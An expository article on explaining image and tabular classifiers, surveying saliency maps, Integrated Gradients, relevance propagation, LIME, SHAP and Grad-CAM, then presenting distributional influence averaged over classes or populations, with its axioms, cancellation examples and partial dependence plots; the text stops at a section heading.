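# Explaining what a neural network does beyond a single classification

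## What explanations of a single prediction compute

An explanation method takes a trained neural network and produces an account of its behaviour that a person can read. People need such methods because training, rather than a programmer, determines how a network separates cats from dogs. Training adjusts millions of numbers, the network's weights, until the answers on a large set of examples are mostly right, and people learn little by reading the weights afterwards. Most explanation methods account for one answer to one input, for example by marking the parts of a photograph that led a network to label it "sports car". Users often want to know something broader, such as what the network relies on across all sports cars, and *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) gives a general way to find this out. The single-input methods came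 first, and the broader ones reuse most of their parts.

### How an image classifier works

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each of them three numbers for red, green and blue, and returns one score for every class it can name. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a typical network of the time: 1.2 million training photographs from the ImageNet collection, 1000 classes, and so 1000 scores per image. The highest score decides the label. A last step, the softmax, usually turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities:

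$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Every class's score appears in the denominator of each probability, so the probability of "sports car" can rise merely because the score of "convertible" fell. Anyone who explains an output therefore has to choose between explaining the score and explaining the probability. Leino and colleagues call the number chosen the quantity of interest.

The network turns pixels into scores through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function, usually the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights across the whole image, and the resulting activations form a grid called a feature map. One map may have high values wherever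 the photograph contains a vertical edge, another wherever it contains something like a wheel. Each unit in a feature map depends on only one patch of the photograph, called its receptive field, and receptive fields get larger in later layers. The final layers are usually fully connected, so every unit takes input from all the units of the previous layer, and the activations no longer form a grid.

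The gradient gives the change in the score per unit of change in a pixel, for a tiny change in that pixel. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient would be the weights. A deep network does not behave like a weighted sum overall, but a weighted sum approximates it close to any one photograph, and the gradient gives the weights. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the gradient for all pixels in a single pass from the scores back to the image. The influence of a feature or an internal unit is the sensitivity of an output to a small change in it.

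### From saliency maps to Integrated Gradients

The saliency map is the simplest method built on the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel of a photograph, took absolute values and kept the largest among the three colour channels. The result is a grey image the same size as the photograph, brightest where a small change to a pixel would change the score most. These maps carry information about where the object is. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, the team used them to draw boxes around objects and reached an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, with a network trained without any information about object positions.

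A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, however, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed what goes wrong with a network of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and a saliency map would be blank. But only the change in $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

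The example separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. Influence is the effect of a further small change in $x$, which is 0 at $x = 2$. Attribution is the amount of the output credited to $x$ being 2 rather than 0, which is 1. Neither quantity approximates the other, since at $x = 0.5$ the influence is 1 and the attribution is 0.5.

Attribution requires a baseline, a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) that represents the absence of the features. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, and for text it can be a vector of zeros. Most attribution methods also require completeness, which means that the attributions of all features add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Completeness determines the attribution if the input has only one feature, but if it has thousands of pixels, completeness determines only the sum of their attributions.

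Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to divide that total. For a network $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice one fades the photograph in from black in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients for each pixel and multiplies the average by the amount the pixel changed. This takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, as completeness requires. With a black baseline, the formula gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, however heavily the network relies on dark regions.

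Two attribution methods can both satisfy completeness and still disagree, even on a simple function. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, the smaller input. The Shapley value, an older rule from game theory, attributes one half to each variable. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, so both are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between them "somewhat subjective". They argued, however, that the straight path from baseline to input is the only one that treats interchangeable variables alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and give new sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. The method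 is therefore a well-motivated choice, but a user who rejects one of the conditions has no reason to accept the result.

Leino and colleagues reject the requirement that influence measures satisfy completeness. They see no reason why sensitivities should sum to the output, because a sensitivity is not a share of anything. They suspect that influence and attribution each have their uses, which seems right, since finding out what would change the score requires a measure of influence, while dividing an insurance premium among its causes requires attribution.

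### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also divides up the output, but by bookkeeping inside the network. The class score is the starting stock of "relevance". Each unit $k$ hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

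$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose a unit holds relevance 2, and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to its sum. They then receive 3 and −1. A unit in the middle of the network adds up what it gets from all the units above it and passes the total on, so every layer holds the same amount, down to the pixels. The output is a heat map in which positive values count as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it. (The formula needs a correction where the denominator comes close to zero.)

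Bach and colleagues acknowledged that the conservation rule alone constrains explanations very little. They constructed a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel could ever count against the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that two networks that compute exactly the same function with different internal wiring can receive different heat maps. This is a serious fault if the aim is to explain the function, but it matters less if the aim is to follow the computation that one particular network carries out.

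### Switching parts of the input off

Another approach is to remove parts of the input and record how the output changes, without examining the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by covering portions of a photograph given to a classifier. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that simulate such removal, the two best known being LIME and SHAP.

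*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only an input and the ability to query the model. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels. It then greys out random selections of patches, often thousands of times, and records the model's probability for one class each time. It fits a weighted sum over the patches to these probabilities, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily and limiting how many patches the sum can include. The output is a short list of patches, or of words for text, each with a positive or negative weight.

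Ribeiro and colleagues' best example is a text classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's list for one post contained "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The list revealed a flaw that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. But a list of words or image patches cannot capture every reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches will express that, because the tone covers the whole image.

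SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, replaces LIME's fitted weights with Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff among the members of a team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average output of the model, the best guess for someone who knows none of the features. They then reveal the features of the input one at a time and note how the expected output moves with each. The order of revealing matters, so a feature's SHAP value is its average effect over all possible orders. For a weighted sum with independent features the result is easy to write down:

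$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value of feature $i$. The influence of the feature is $w_i$ alone, so a feature with a large weight and an ordinary value has high influence and an attribution near zero.

SHAP values add up to the output minus the average output, which is completeness with the data distribution as the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a single definition of completeness for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and proves that complete attributions can mislead users about how a model behaves. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and relevance propagation produce explanations of the same additive form as SHAP, and that only Shapley values of this form satisfy three conditions they consider desirable. Their theorem holds for a given way of removing features, and that choice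 affects the explanation. Computing the values exactly is impractical for more than a few features, and the usual shortcut treats the features as independent, so the model may have to score combinations that never occur in real data.

### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), uses the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer, which represent large parts of objects but still form a grid. It computes the gradient of one class score at every cell of every map, then averages the gradients within each map to get that map's weight. It adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper used, which is enlarged to cover the photograph.

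Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, but they can distinguish between classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marked the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", while several older pixel-level methods gave nearly the same picture for both classes. Grad-CAM also works for any output that has a gradient, such as a word in a caption. Its values do not sum to the score, so it is not an attribution method in the strict sense. It computes a weight for each feature map, but the final sum merges the weighted maps into one picture of where the evidence lies.

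### Finding what excites a unit

An older line of work begins with a unit and searches for inputs that activate it strongly. Simonyan and colleagues credit the technique to Dumitru Erhan and co-workers, who published it in 2009. One starts from a blank image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation at every pixel, nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats, while the weights of the network stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes by searching for the image $I$ that maximises

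$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$$

in which the second term, with a strength $\lambda$ that the user sets, keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. They used the score because a search on the softmax probability can succeed by pushing other classes down, and the pictures it gave were less clear. The results are ghostly composites that show several aspects of a class at once. Other researchers skip the synthesis and look through a dataset for the real images that activate a unit most.

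Pictures of this kind are appealing because they are not tied to one photograph. For an internal unit, however, they show what the unit responds to, but not whether its response affects the decision. A unit can be highly active on every photograph of a car yet have little effect on the decision, because its outgoing weights are close to zero or other units cancel its contribution. Leino and colleagues ranked units by activation and by influence, and found that activation was a much poorer guide to which units a class depends on.

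### One input, one score, one list

The single-input methods date from 2013 to 2017, and several are still in daily use. Grad-CAM is the most common in medical imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) lists it for 36 of 61 studies. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review from the same year, found it or a closely related method in 21 of 32, relevance propagation in five, and Integrated Gradients or plain saliency maps in four. SHAP and LIME dominate for tabular data, according to the review *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Outside medicine, *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports SHAP in 39 of 56 scientific papers that used an explanation method, but the share is probably inflated because "SHAP" was one of the search terms. These figures are counts of publications, so they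 are only indirect evidence of what companies use.

These methods all take one input and one output score chosen by the user, and return one list of numbers, with an entry for each pixel, patch, word or table column. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems, describes this shared trait as a "point-in-time, prediction-level orientation". Of the 61 dental studies, 49 offered explanations of individual predictions only. For images, the list is hard to apply to another image because its entries refer to positions, and the same position can show a wheel in one photograph and sky in another.

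## The questions a single-prediction explanation leaves open

Many of the questions people have about a classifier are behavioural questions about a whole set of inputs, or about a difference between two labels, two inputs, two groups of people or two networks. Leino and colleagues objected to single-input methods because the results for one input do not carry over to others. How much a collection of heat maps can make up for this depends on the question.

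### What a network relies on across a class

Suppose a network recognises ships accurately, and its owner wants to know whether it responds to the ships or to the water around them. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives water as an example of a feature that often accompanies ships in photographs without making anything a ship. If the heat map for one photograph marks the sea, the owner learns that the sea counted towards that photograph's score, but not whether it counts for most ships or only for small, distant ones, or how the network would classify a ship in dry dock.

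The owner could make a heat map for every ship in the collection and average them, position by position, but the average would mostly show where photographers place ships in the frame. Averaging works better for tables, where the third column is income for every applicant, although opposite effects can cancel. A feature that raises half of the scores by 2 and lowers the other half by 2 has an average effect of zero. Averaging the sizes of the effects and ignoring their signs avoids this, but the result no longer shows whether the feature raises or lowers the scores. For photographs, she needs something that means the same thing in every image, such as "water" instead of "the lower left corner".

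### Why one label rather than another

A user may accept that a photograph shows a car but ask why the network answered "sports car" rather than "convertible". Suppose the wheels add 5 points to both scores, while the hard roof adds 1 to "sports car" and subtracts 2 from "convertible". A heat map for "sports car" will show bright wheels and a faint roof, even though the roof accounts for the entire 3-point difference between the two scores.

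The heat map correctly explains one score, but the user asked a comparative question of the form "why P rather than Q?". P is the fact, the outcome that occurred, and Q is the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), people typically understand even a plain "why?" relative to a set of relevant alternatives, which often depends on context, including the asker's interests. The same fact can therefore need different explanations for different foils. Wheels and headlights explain why a network answered "sports car" rather than "cat", but not why it answered "sports car" rather than "convertible".

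In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton asks what separates the causes that explain an event from those that do not. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Under his difference condition, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to occur. The same room held just as much oxygen an hour earlier and did not burn, so only the spark meets the condition. In the photograph, the hard roof is a cause of "sports car", and its counterpart, a folded soft top that would have favoured "convertible", is missing. The wheels are also a cause of "sports car", but they support "convertible" just as well, so they do not explain why the label was "sports car" rather than "convertible".

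A comparative question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer can leave out everything that the fact and the foil share. This helps less when they share little. If someone asks why the network answered "sports car" rather than "teapot", nearly everything in the photograph is relevant to the difference, so the answer is hardly shorter than a full account. Some philosophers think every why-question has a foil, even if nobody states it, while others think people sometimes just want the whole causal story, for instance out of curiosity. On either view, a user with a foil in mind needs a way to specify it.

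A heat map for the softmax probability does take other labels into account. For class $c$ and pixel $x_i$, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

This compares class $c$ with every other class and weights each comparison by the probability the network gives to the other class. If "convertible" is the only serious rival, the map nearly answers the user's question. If the network also gives some probability to "racing car" and "taxi", the map mixes several foils in proportions the user did not choose.

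### Why two inputs got different labels

An alternative question compares an actual event with a hypothetical foil, such as why a network labeled a photograph "sports car" rather than "convertible". The foil is hypothetical because the network gave the photograph only one label. People also ask congruent questions, which compare two actual events, such as why photograph *a* got "sports car" while photograph *b* got "convertible".

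Asking why a network labelled a photograph "sports car" rather than "convertible" requires a different kind of answer from asking why it gave those labels to two different photographs, which is a congruent question. On a single photograph the labels exclude each other, so anything that favours "convertible" counts against "sports car". Two photographs could both have received "sports car", so the answer to a congruent question has to be a difference between them. Philosophers have often treated the two cases alike. One of their stock examples asks why Smith, rather than Jones, developed paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis. This is a congruent question, because both men could have developed it. A good answer is that only Smith had syphilis, even though most people with syphilis never get paresis. An answer can therefore identify a difference between two cases and still be a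 poor basis for predicting the outcome.

Two single-input explanations sometimes answer a congruent question. If a lender's model is a weighted sum of independent features, the SHAP values of two applicants differ by $w_i(a_i - b_i)$ for feature $i$, and these differences add up to the gap between their scores. For photographs, subtracting one heat map from the other fails because positions in the two photographs do not match. Even if they did, each map would describe the network's behaviour around its own photograph, so neither would show whether photograph *b* would have been classified as a "sports car" if it had the roof from photograph *a*.

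Philosophers also recognise contrasts over time, such as why an object has one property now and had another last year. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same photograph the same label every time, so a change in the label has to come from a change in the input or the network. Explaining why a patient's new eye scan got a worse grade than last year's therefore means comparing two inputs, while explaining why the same scan got a worse grade after a software update means comparing two networks.

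### Why two groups fare differently

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants in group A higher scores, on average, than applicants in group B. Income moves individual scores by up to 5 points in either direction, but incomes are spread the same way in both groups. Postcode adds 1 point for everyone in group A and subtracts 1 for everyone in group B. If the lender explains each decision separately, income will be the largest factor for most applicants and postcode will look minor. Yet postcode accounts for the entire 2-point difference between the groups' average scores.

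Each of those lists can be correct without answering the lender's question, because each compares one applicant with the average applicant, and the lender wants to compare two groups. To do that, the lender needs the typical contribution of each feature in each group, and has to decide whether "fare differently" means a gap in average scores, approval rates or error rates. These gaps can have different causes. If the model approves everyone above a certain score, postcode changes the decision only for applicants close to that score, so the gap in approvals depends on how many people in each group are close to it.

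### What a set of errors has in common

A developer who finds that a network labels some trucks "car" will want to know whether the errors have a shared cause. Canizales and colleagues use this example, and they define a behaviour in a way that covers it. A behaviour is a set $B$ of images on which some chosen function $f$ takes the same value:

$$f(v_1) = f(v_2) \quad \text{for all } v_1, v_2 \in B$$

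For the trucks, $f(v)$ is true if the correct label of image $v$ is "truck" and the network's label is "car", and $B$ contains images for which $f(v)$ is true. If $f$ requires both labels to be "truck", the behaviour is correct recognition of trucks. Canizales and colleagues concentrate on these two types, errors of a given kind and correct answers for a given class, but the definition allows many others. The function could pick out photographs taken at night, or inputs on which two networks disagree. It could even be a constant, in which case any collection of images counts as a behaviour. The definition therefore requires the user to state the rule that groups the images, but it does not guarantee that they have anything interesting in common.

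A heat map for one truck misclassified as a car shows which parts of that photograph supported the label "car". Collecting the maps for all the misclassified trucks helps only if the developer also looks at maps for correctly classified trucks. If the wheels are bright in every map of an error but equally bright in the maps of correctly classified trucks, they do not explain the errors. The difference condition applies here too, with the correctly classified trucks corresponding to the room that did not burn.

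Questions about errors also have practical limits. The function $f$ uses the correct label, so the developer needs images that people have already labelled. And an accurate network makes few errors for the developer to study. The networks that Canizales and colleagues studied were more than 85% accurate, and a typical set of one kind of error contained fewer than 100 images. In a set that small, some features will be common by chance.

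### What matters overall, and how two networks differ

Which features matter most to a network depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each kind of input. Leino and colleagues trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Their collection had 39,539 photographs without signs of the disease and 14,042 spread fairly evenly over four grades of severity. A ranking of features over the whole collection would give healthy eyes 74% of the weight and the mildest grade, whose only visible sign is tiny bulges in the blood vessels, about 7%. A feature the network uses only to detect that grade could rank low even if it is the one a doctor cares about most. Weighting all five grades equally would give a different ranking, and neither weighting is wrong. A single heat map can't supply either ranking, because it doesn't show how common its photograph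 is.

A developer who retrains a model or chooses between two suppliers needs to compare networks. Two networks can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. Heat maps for one photograph show at most how the networks differ on that photograph, and heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation can differ even if the networks compute the same function. Comparing internal units directly does not help, because unit 57 in one network generally does not correspond to unit 57 in the other. The developer can instead compare the networks' outputs on the same set of inputs, or compare how much each network relies on something both can detect, such as a patch of the image or a named concept.

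### Which choices the earlier methods offered

Leino and colleagues compared their method with six earlier ones by what each lets the user choose: the quantity of interest, the distribution of interest (the inputs and their weights), and whether to examine units inside the network.

| Method | Quantity | Distribution | Internal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-directed explanations | yes | yes | yes |
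| Integrated Gradients | no | partly | no |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | no | partly | no |
| Saliency maps | no | no | no |
| Deconvolution | no | no | partly |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | partly |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | no | no | partly |

The partial marks for distribution refer to the choice of baseline. In Integrated Gradients, the user can change where the path starts by choosing another baseline, but the path always ends at the one photograph being explained, so it cannot represent all sports cars. Simple Taylor decomposition approximates the score by a weighted sum around a reference image that the user chooses.

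The partial marks for internal units mean something different. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, like relevance propagation, send a signal back through the layers, with special rules for passing it through the rectifiers. All three compute values for internal units, but only as a step towards a picture in pixels.

This table is more useful as a list of choices than as a ranking of methods. Leino and colleagues drew it up to show where their own method stood, and its three columns are that method's three settings, so their method necessarily gets full marks. The table also leaves out LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM would probably have earned at least partial marks in two columns, because it can explain any chosen output and assigns weights to internal feature maps. The column for quantity is the most debatable, because several of the older methods work just as well on a difference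 between two scores as on one score, even if their inventors rarely used them that way.

### Three choices that define a question

Each question about the network's behaviour is fully specified once the user has chosen the inputs, the quantity and the units. The inputs and the quantity are enough to distinguish the questions from one another.

| Question | Inputs | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| What does the network rely on for ships? | all photographs of ships | score for "ship" |
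| Why "sports car" rather than "convertible"? | one photograph | "sports car" score minus "convertible" score |
| Why did *a* get "sports car" and *b* "convertible"? | the two photographs, separately | the same difference of scores |
| Why does group A do better than group B? | the applicants of each group, separately | score, approval or error |
| Why does the network take some trucks for cars? | misread trucks and correctly read trucks, separately | "car" score minus "truck" score |
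| What matters overall? | all inputs, in stated proportions | score of the label the network gives |
| How do two networks differ? | one set of inputs for both | output of one network minus output of the other |

A single-input explanation usually covers one photograph and one score. The influence measure of Leino and colleagues lets the user choose the set of inputs and the quantity to explain, then averages that quantity's gradient over the inputs. For one photograph and one class score, the measure gives the gradient used in an ordinary saliency map.

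The third choice determines what the explanation consists of. Leino and colleagues make it by cutting the network at a layer, and they call the cut a slice. The part before the cut, $h$, turns the input into that layer's activations, and the part after it, $g$, turns those activations into the quantity of interest, so $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The explanation then lists units at the cut. Cutting at the input gives pixels, and a pixel in the same position can show different things in different photographs. A unit further in may respond to wheels wherever they appear, so its influence can be averaged over many photographs and still be about wheels. Canizales and colleagues also work with activations inside the network, but their explanations consist of named concepts, such as "harbour" for ships or "forest" for deer. Their inputs are the images in a behaviour, and their quantity of interest is the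 network's label, which either stays the same or changes when they erase concepts from the activations.

To answer a question that compares two sets of inputs, the user has to compute a result for each set separately and then compare the results. In the lender's case, pooling all applicants would average the +1 for postcode in group A with the −1 in group B. If the groups were equally large, the average for postcode would be zero, even though postcode accounts for the whole gap.

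## Averaging influence over a class or population of inputs

Anyone who asks what a network relies on for ships has to turn "ships" into something a formula can use. Leino and colleagues use a probability distribution $P$, the distribution of interest, which gives every possible input a weight. The influence of feature $i$ on the quantity of interest $f$ is the average of the partial derivative over the inputs, weighted by $P$:

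$$\chi_i(f, P) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x} P(x)\, dx$$

This measure is called distributional influence. For a folder of photographs, the integral becomes an ordinary mean. One runs backpropagation on each photograph, adds up the gradients pixel by pixel and divides by the number of photographs. If a pixel's result is 0.3, brightening that pixel by a tiny amount raises the quantity by 0.3 times that amount, on average over the folder.

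The definition requires $f$ to be continuous and differentiable. A neural network's score for a loan applicant usually is, but the decision to approve or reject is not, because it jumps at the threshold and stays constant elsewhere. A lender interested in approvals therefore has to study the score. Influence also has units, so comparing the influence of different inputs means little until they are on a common scale. For example, a model may add 0.001 points per dollar of income and 0.1 points per year of age.

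### From one photograph to a whole dataset

If $P$ puts all its weight on one photograph, the average has a single term, which is the gradient used in an ordinary saliency map. If $P$ spreads its weight evenly over all photographs of ships, the average describes what raises the "ship" score across the class. If $P$ spreads its weight evenly over the whole dataset, the average describes which features matter generally, with each class counting in proportion to its size.

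The inputs need not be real photographs. Let $P$ be uniform on the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to an input $x$. Then

$$\chi_i(f, P) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

which is the Integrated Gradients formula without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in front. Without that factor, the result is an average sensitivity along the line instead of a share of the output.

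This choice of $P$ also helps with features whose effect has levelled off, where the gradient at the input is 0. Leino and colleagues accept that their measure can miss such features, and they address this by building the baseline into the distribution. For photographs, the drawback is that with a black baseline the line consists of darkened copies of one picture, and a network's response to those may reveal little about its response to ordinary photographs.

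### Three axioms and a short proof

There are many ways to summarise a set of gradients, such as the mean, the median or the largest. Leino and colleagues justify the mean with three axioms that no other summary satisfies.

*Linear agreement* covers the easy case. If the quantity is a weighted sum, the influence of a feature is its weight, whatever the distribution:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i \;\Rightarrow\; \chi_i(f, P) = \alpha_i$$

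*Distributional marginality* concerns two functions whose partial derivatives for feature $i$ agree at every input that can occur under $P$. The feature must then have the same influence in both, however much the functions differ elsewhere:

$$P\!\left(\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_i}\right) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \chi_i(f_1, P) = \chi_i(f_2, P)$$

*Distribution linearity* concerns mixtures. If 70% of the inputs come from one group and 30% from another, the influence over everyone must be 0.7 times the influence in the first group plus 0.3 times the influence in the second. In general, for a mixture of distributions $P_a$ with weights $g(a)$,

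$$P = \int g(a)\, P_a\, da \;\Rightarrow\; \chi_i(f, P) = \int g(a)\, \chi_i(f, P_a)\, da$$

The proof starts with a distribution $P_a$ that puts all its weight on a single input $a$. Let $c$ be the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ at $a$, and define a second function $f'(x) = c\,x_i$. If $f = x_1 x_2$ and $a = (2, 3)$, for instance, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 3, so $f' = 3x_1$. By linear agreement, the influence of $x_i$ in $f'$ is $c$. The two functions have the same derivative at $a$, the only input that can occur, so by distributional marginality the influence of $x_i$ in $f$ is also $c$. For a single input, then, influence has to be the gradient. Any other distribution is a mixture of single inputs, each with weight $P(a)$, and distribution linearity turns the gradients into their weighted average:

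$$\chi_i(f, P) = \int P(a) \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{a} da$$

The linear agreement axiom fixes the scale and sign of an influence measure. It rules out SHAP values as a measure of influence, because a feature's SHAP value in a weighted sum depends on both its weight and how far the feature is from its average. Someone who wants an attribution will reject the axiom for that reason, but attribution is a different quantity from influence.

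Distributional marginality keeps the explanation close to the inputs under study, which Leino and colleagues want because a deep network's behaviour is unpredictable on inputs unlike its data. But even the gradient at a real photograph depends partly on how the network treats unreal ones, because real photographs probably occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel grids, and changing one pixel while holding the rest fixed generally leaves that region. The axiom also assumes that influence should be measured by derivatives. A critic who would rather test a feature by removing it can object that two networks may have identical gradients on every photograph and still react differently when someone greys out the roof of a car.

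Distribution linearity is the axiom most open to challenge for questions about a population. It gives common inputs more weight than rare ones, but it also makes the answer for a group an average of the answers for its members, so positive influences cancel negative ones.

### How a feature that always matters can average to zero

Suppose a network computes $f = x_1 x_2$, and a class has two equally common members, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, both with output 1. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the influence of $x_1$ is $+1$ at the first point and $-1$ at the second. The class average is 0, as it would be if the network ignored $x_1$, even though a small change in $x_1$ changes the output at both points. Similarly, darkening a pixel at the edge of a tyre can strengthen the edge against a pale road but weaken it against a black one.

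Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline avoids the cancellation here. On the way from $(0, 0)$ to $(x_1, x_2)$ the gradient for $x_1$ is $\alpha x_2$, and its average is $x_2/2$. Multiplying by the distance travelled, $x_1$, gives

$$\text{IG}_1 = \frac{x_1 x_2}{2}$$

which is $1/2$ at both points. The class average is therefore $1/2$ too. The multiplication makes the difference, since the average gradients along the two lines are $+1/2$ and $-1/2$ and would still cancel. At $(-1, -1)$ the gradient is negative but so is the displacement from the baseline, and their product is positive.

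Attributions can cancel as well. If the population also contains $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, where the output is $-1$, $x_1$ gets an attribution of $-1/2$ at each of those points, and its average over all four is 0. Within the original class, the attributions agreed because both members had the same high output and $x_1$ contributed to it. Averaging Integrated Gradients is therefore often safer over a class than over a whole dataset, but only if the baseline makes sense for every member of the class.

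A user can still use gradients by averaging their absolute values, which gives 1 in the example. This satisfies distributional marginality and distribution linearity but breaks linear agreement, because a feature with weight $-5$ gets an influence of 5. A measure that keeps the sign and prevents cancellation, such as the single largest gradient, violates distribution linearity.

Another solution is to report the spread alongside the average. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures heterogeneity as the variance of a feature's individual effects around their mean, then takes the square root to return to the units of the output. For the gradients in the example, this gives an average of 0 and a typical deviation of 1, whereas a feature with no effect would have 0 for both. This requires little extra computation because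 the individual gradients were already computed for the average.

### Partial dependence plots

Statisticians were asking population-level questions about tables long before deep networks took over image recognition. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced a new way of building predictions from many small decision trees, and with it a way to look inside the result, the partial dependence plot. To see how a lender's model uses income, one sets the income of every applicant in the table to 20,000, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. Repeating this for 30,000, 40,000 and so on gives a curve. For feature $j$ and a value $v$,

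$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(v,\, x^{(n)}_{-j}\big)$$

where $x^{(n)}_{-j}$ stands for the other columns of applicant $n$. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, and *Greedy Function Approximation* already names neural networks among the models it suits.

The curve is closely related to distributional influence. Its slope at $v$ is the average partial derivative over a population in which everyone has the value $v$ and the other features vary as they do in the data. The curve can show that an effect rises and then levels off, which a single average over all values would hide.

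One might instead average the outputs for only the applicants who earn 20,000. Friedman advised against this because it mixes the effect of income with the effects of everything correlated with it. If low earners tend to be young and the model gives younger applicants lower scores, the curve would rise with income even if the model did not use income. Resetting the income column avoids this but can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a full-time surgeon on 20,000. For this reason, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a review from August 2026, advises against partial dependence plots for highly correlated features.

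Cancellation affects partial dependence in the same way as average gradients. For $x_1 x_2$ with the class above, the curve for $x_1$ is $(v - v)/2 = 0$ at every value $v$. Friedman knew of this limitation and recommended the plots for cases where a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features. He suggested checking this by drawing the curve for a few individual rows. He also plotted pairs of features together. In a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, gallium and zirconium each had little effect on the prediction when the other was very low, and more effect as the other increased.

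His paper contains a single-number measure too, which avoids cancellation and sets features on a common scale:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^{2}\right]\cdot \text{var}(x_j)}$$

Squaring removes the signs, and multiplying by the variance turns an effect per dollar into an effect per typical difference in income. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, the result is 1. Like the average of absolute gradients, this measure shows how much a feature matters but not in which direction.

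### Looking behind the average curve

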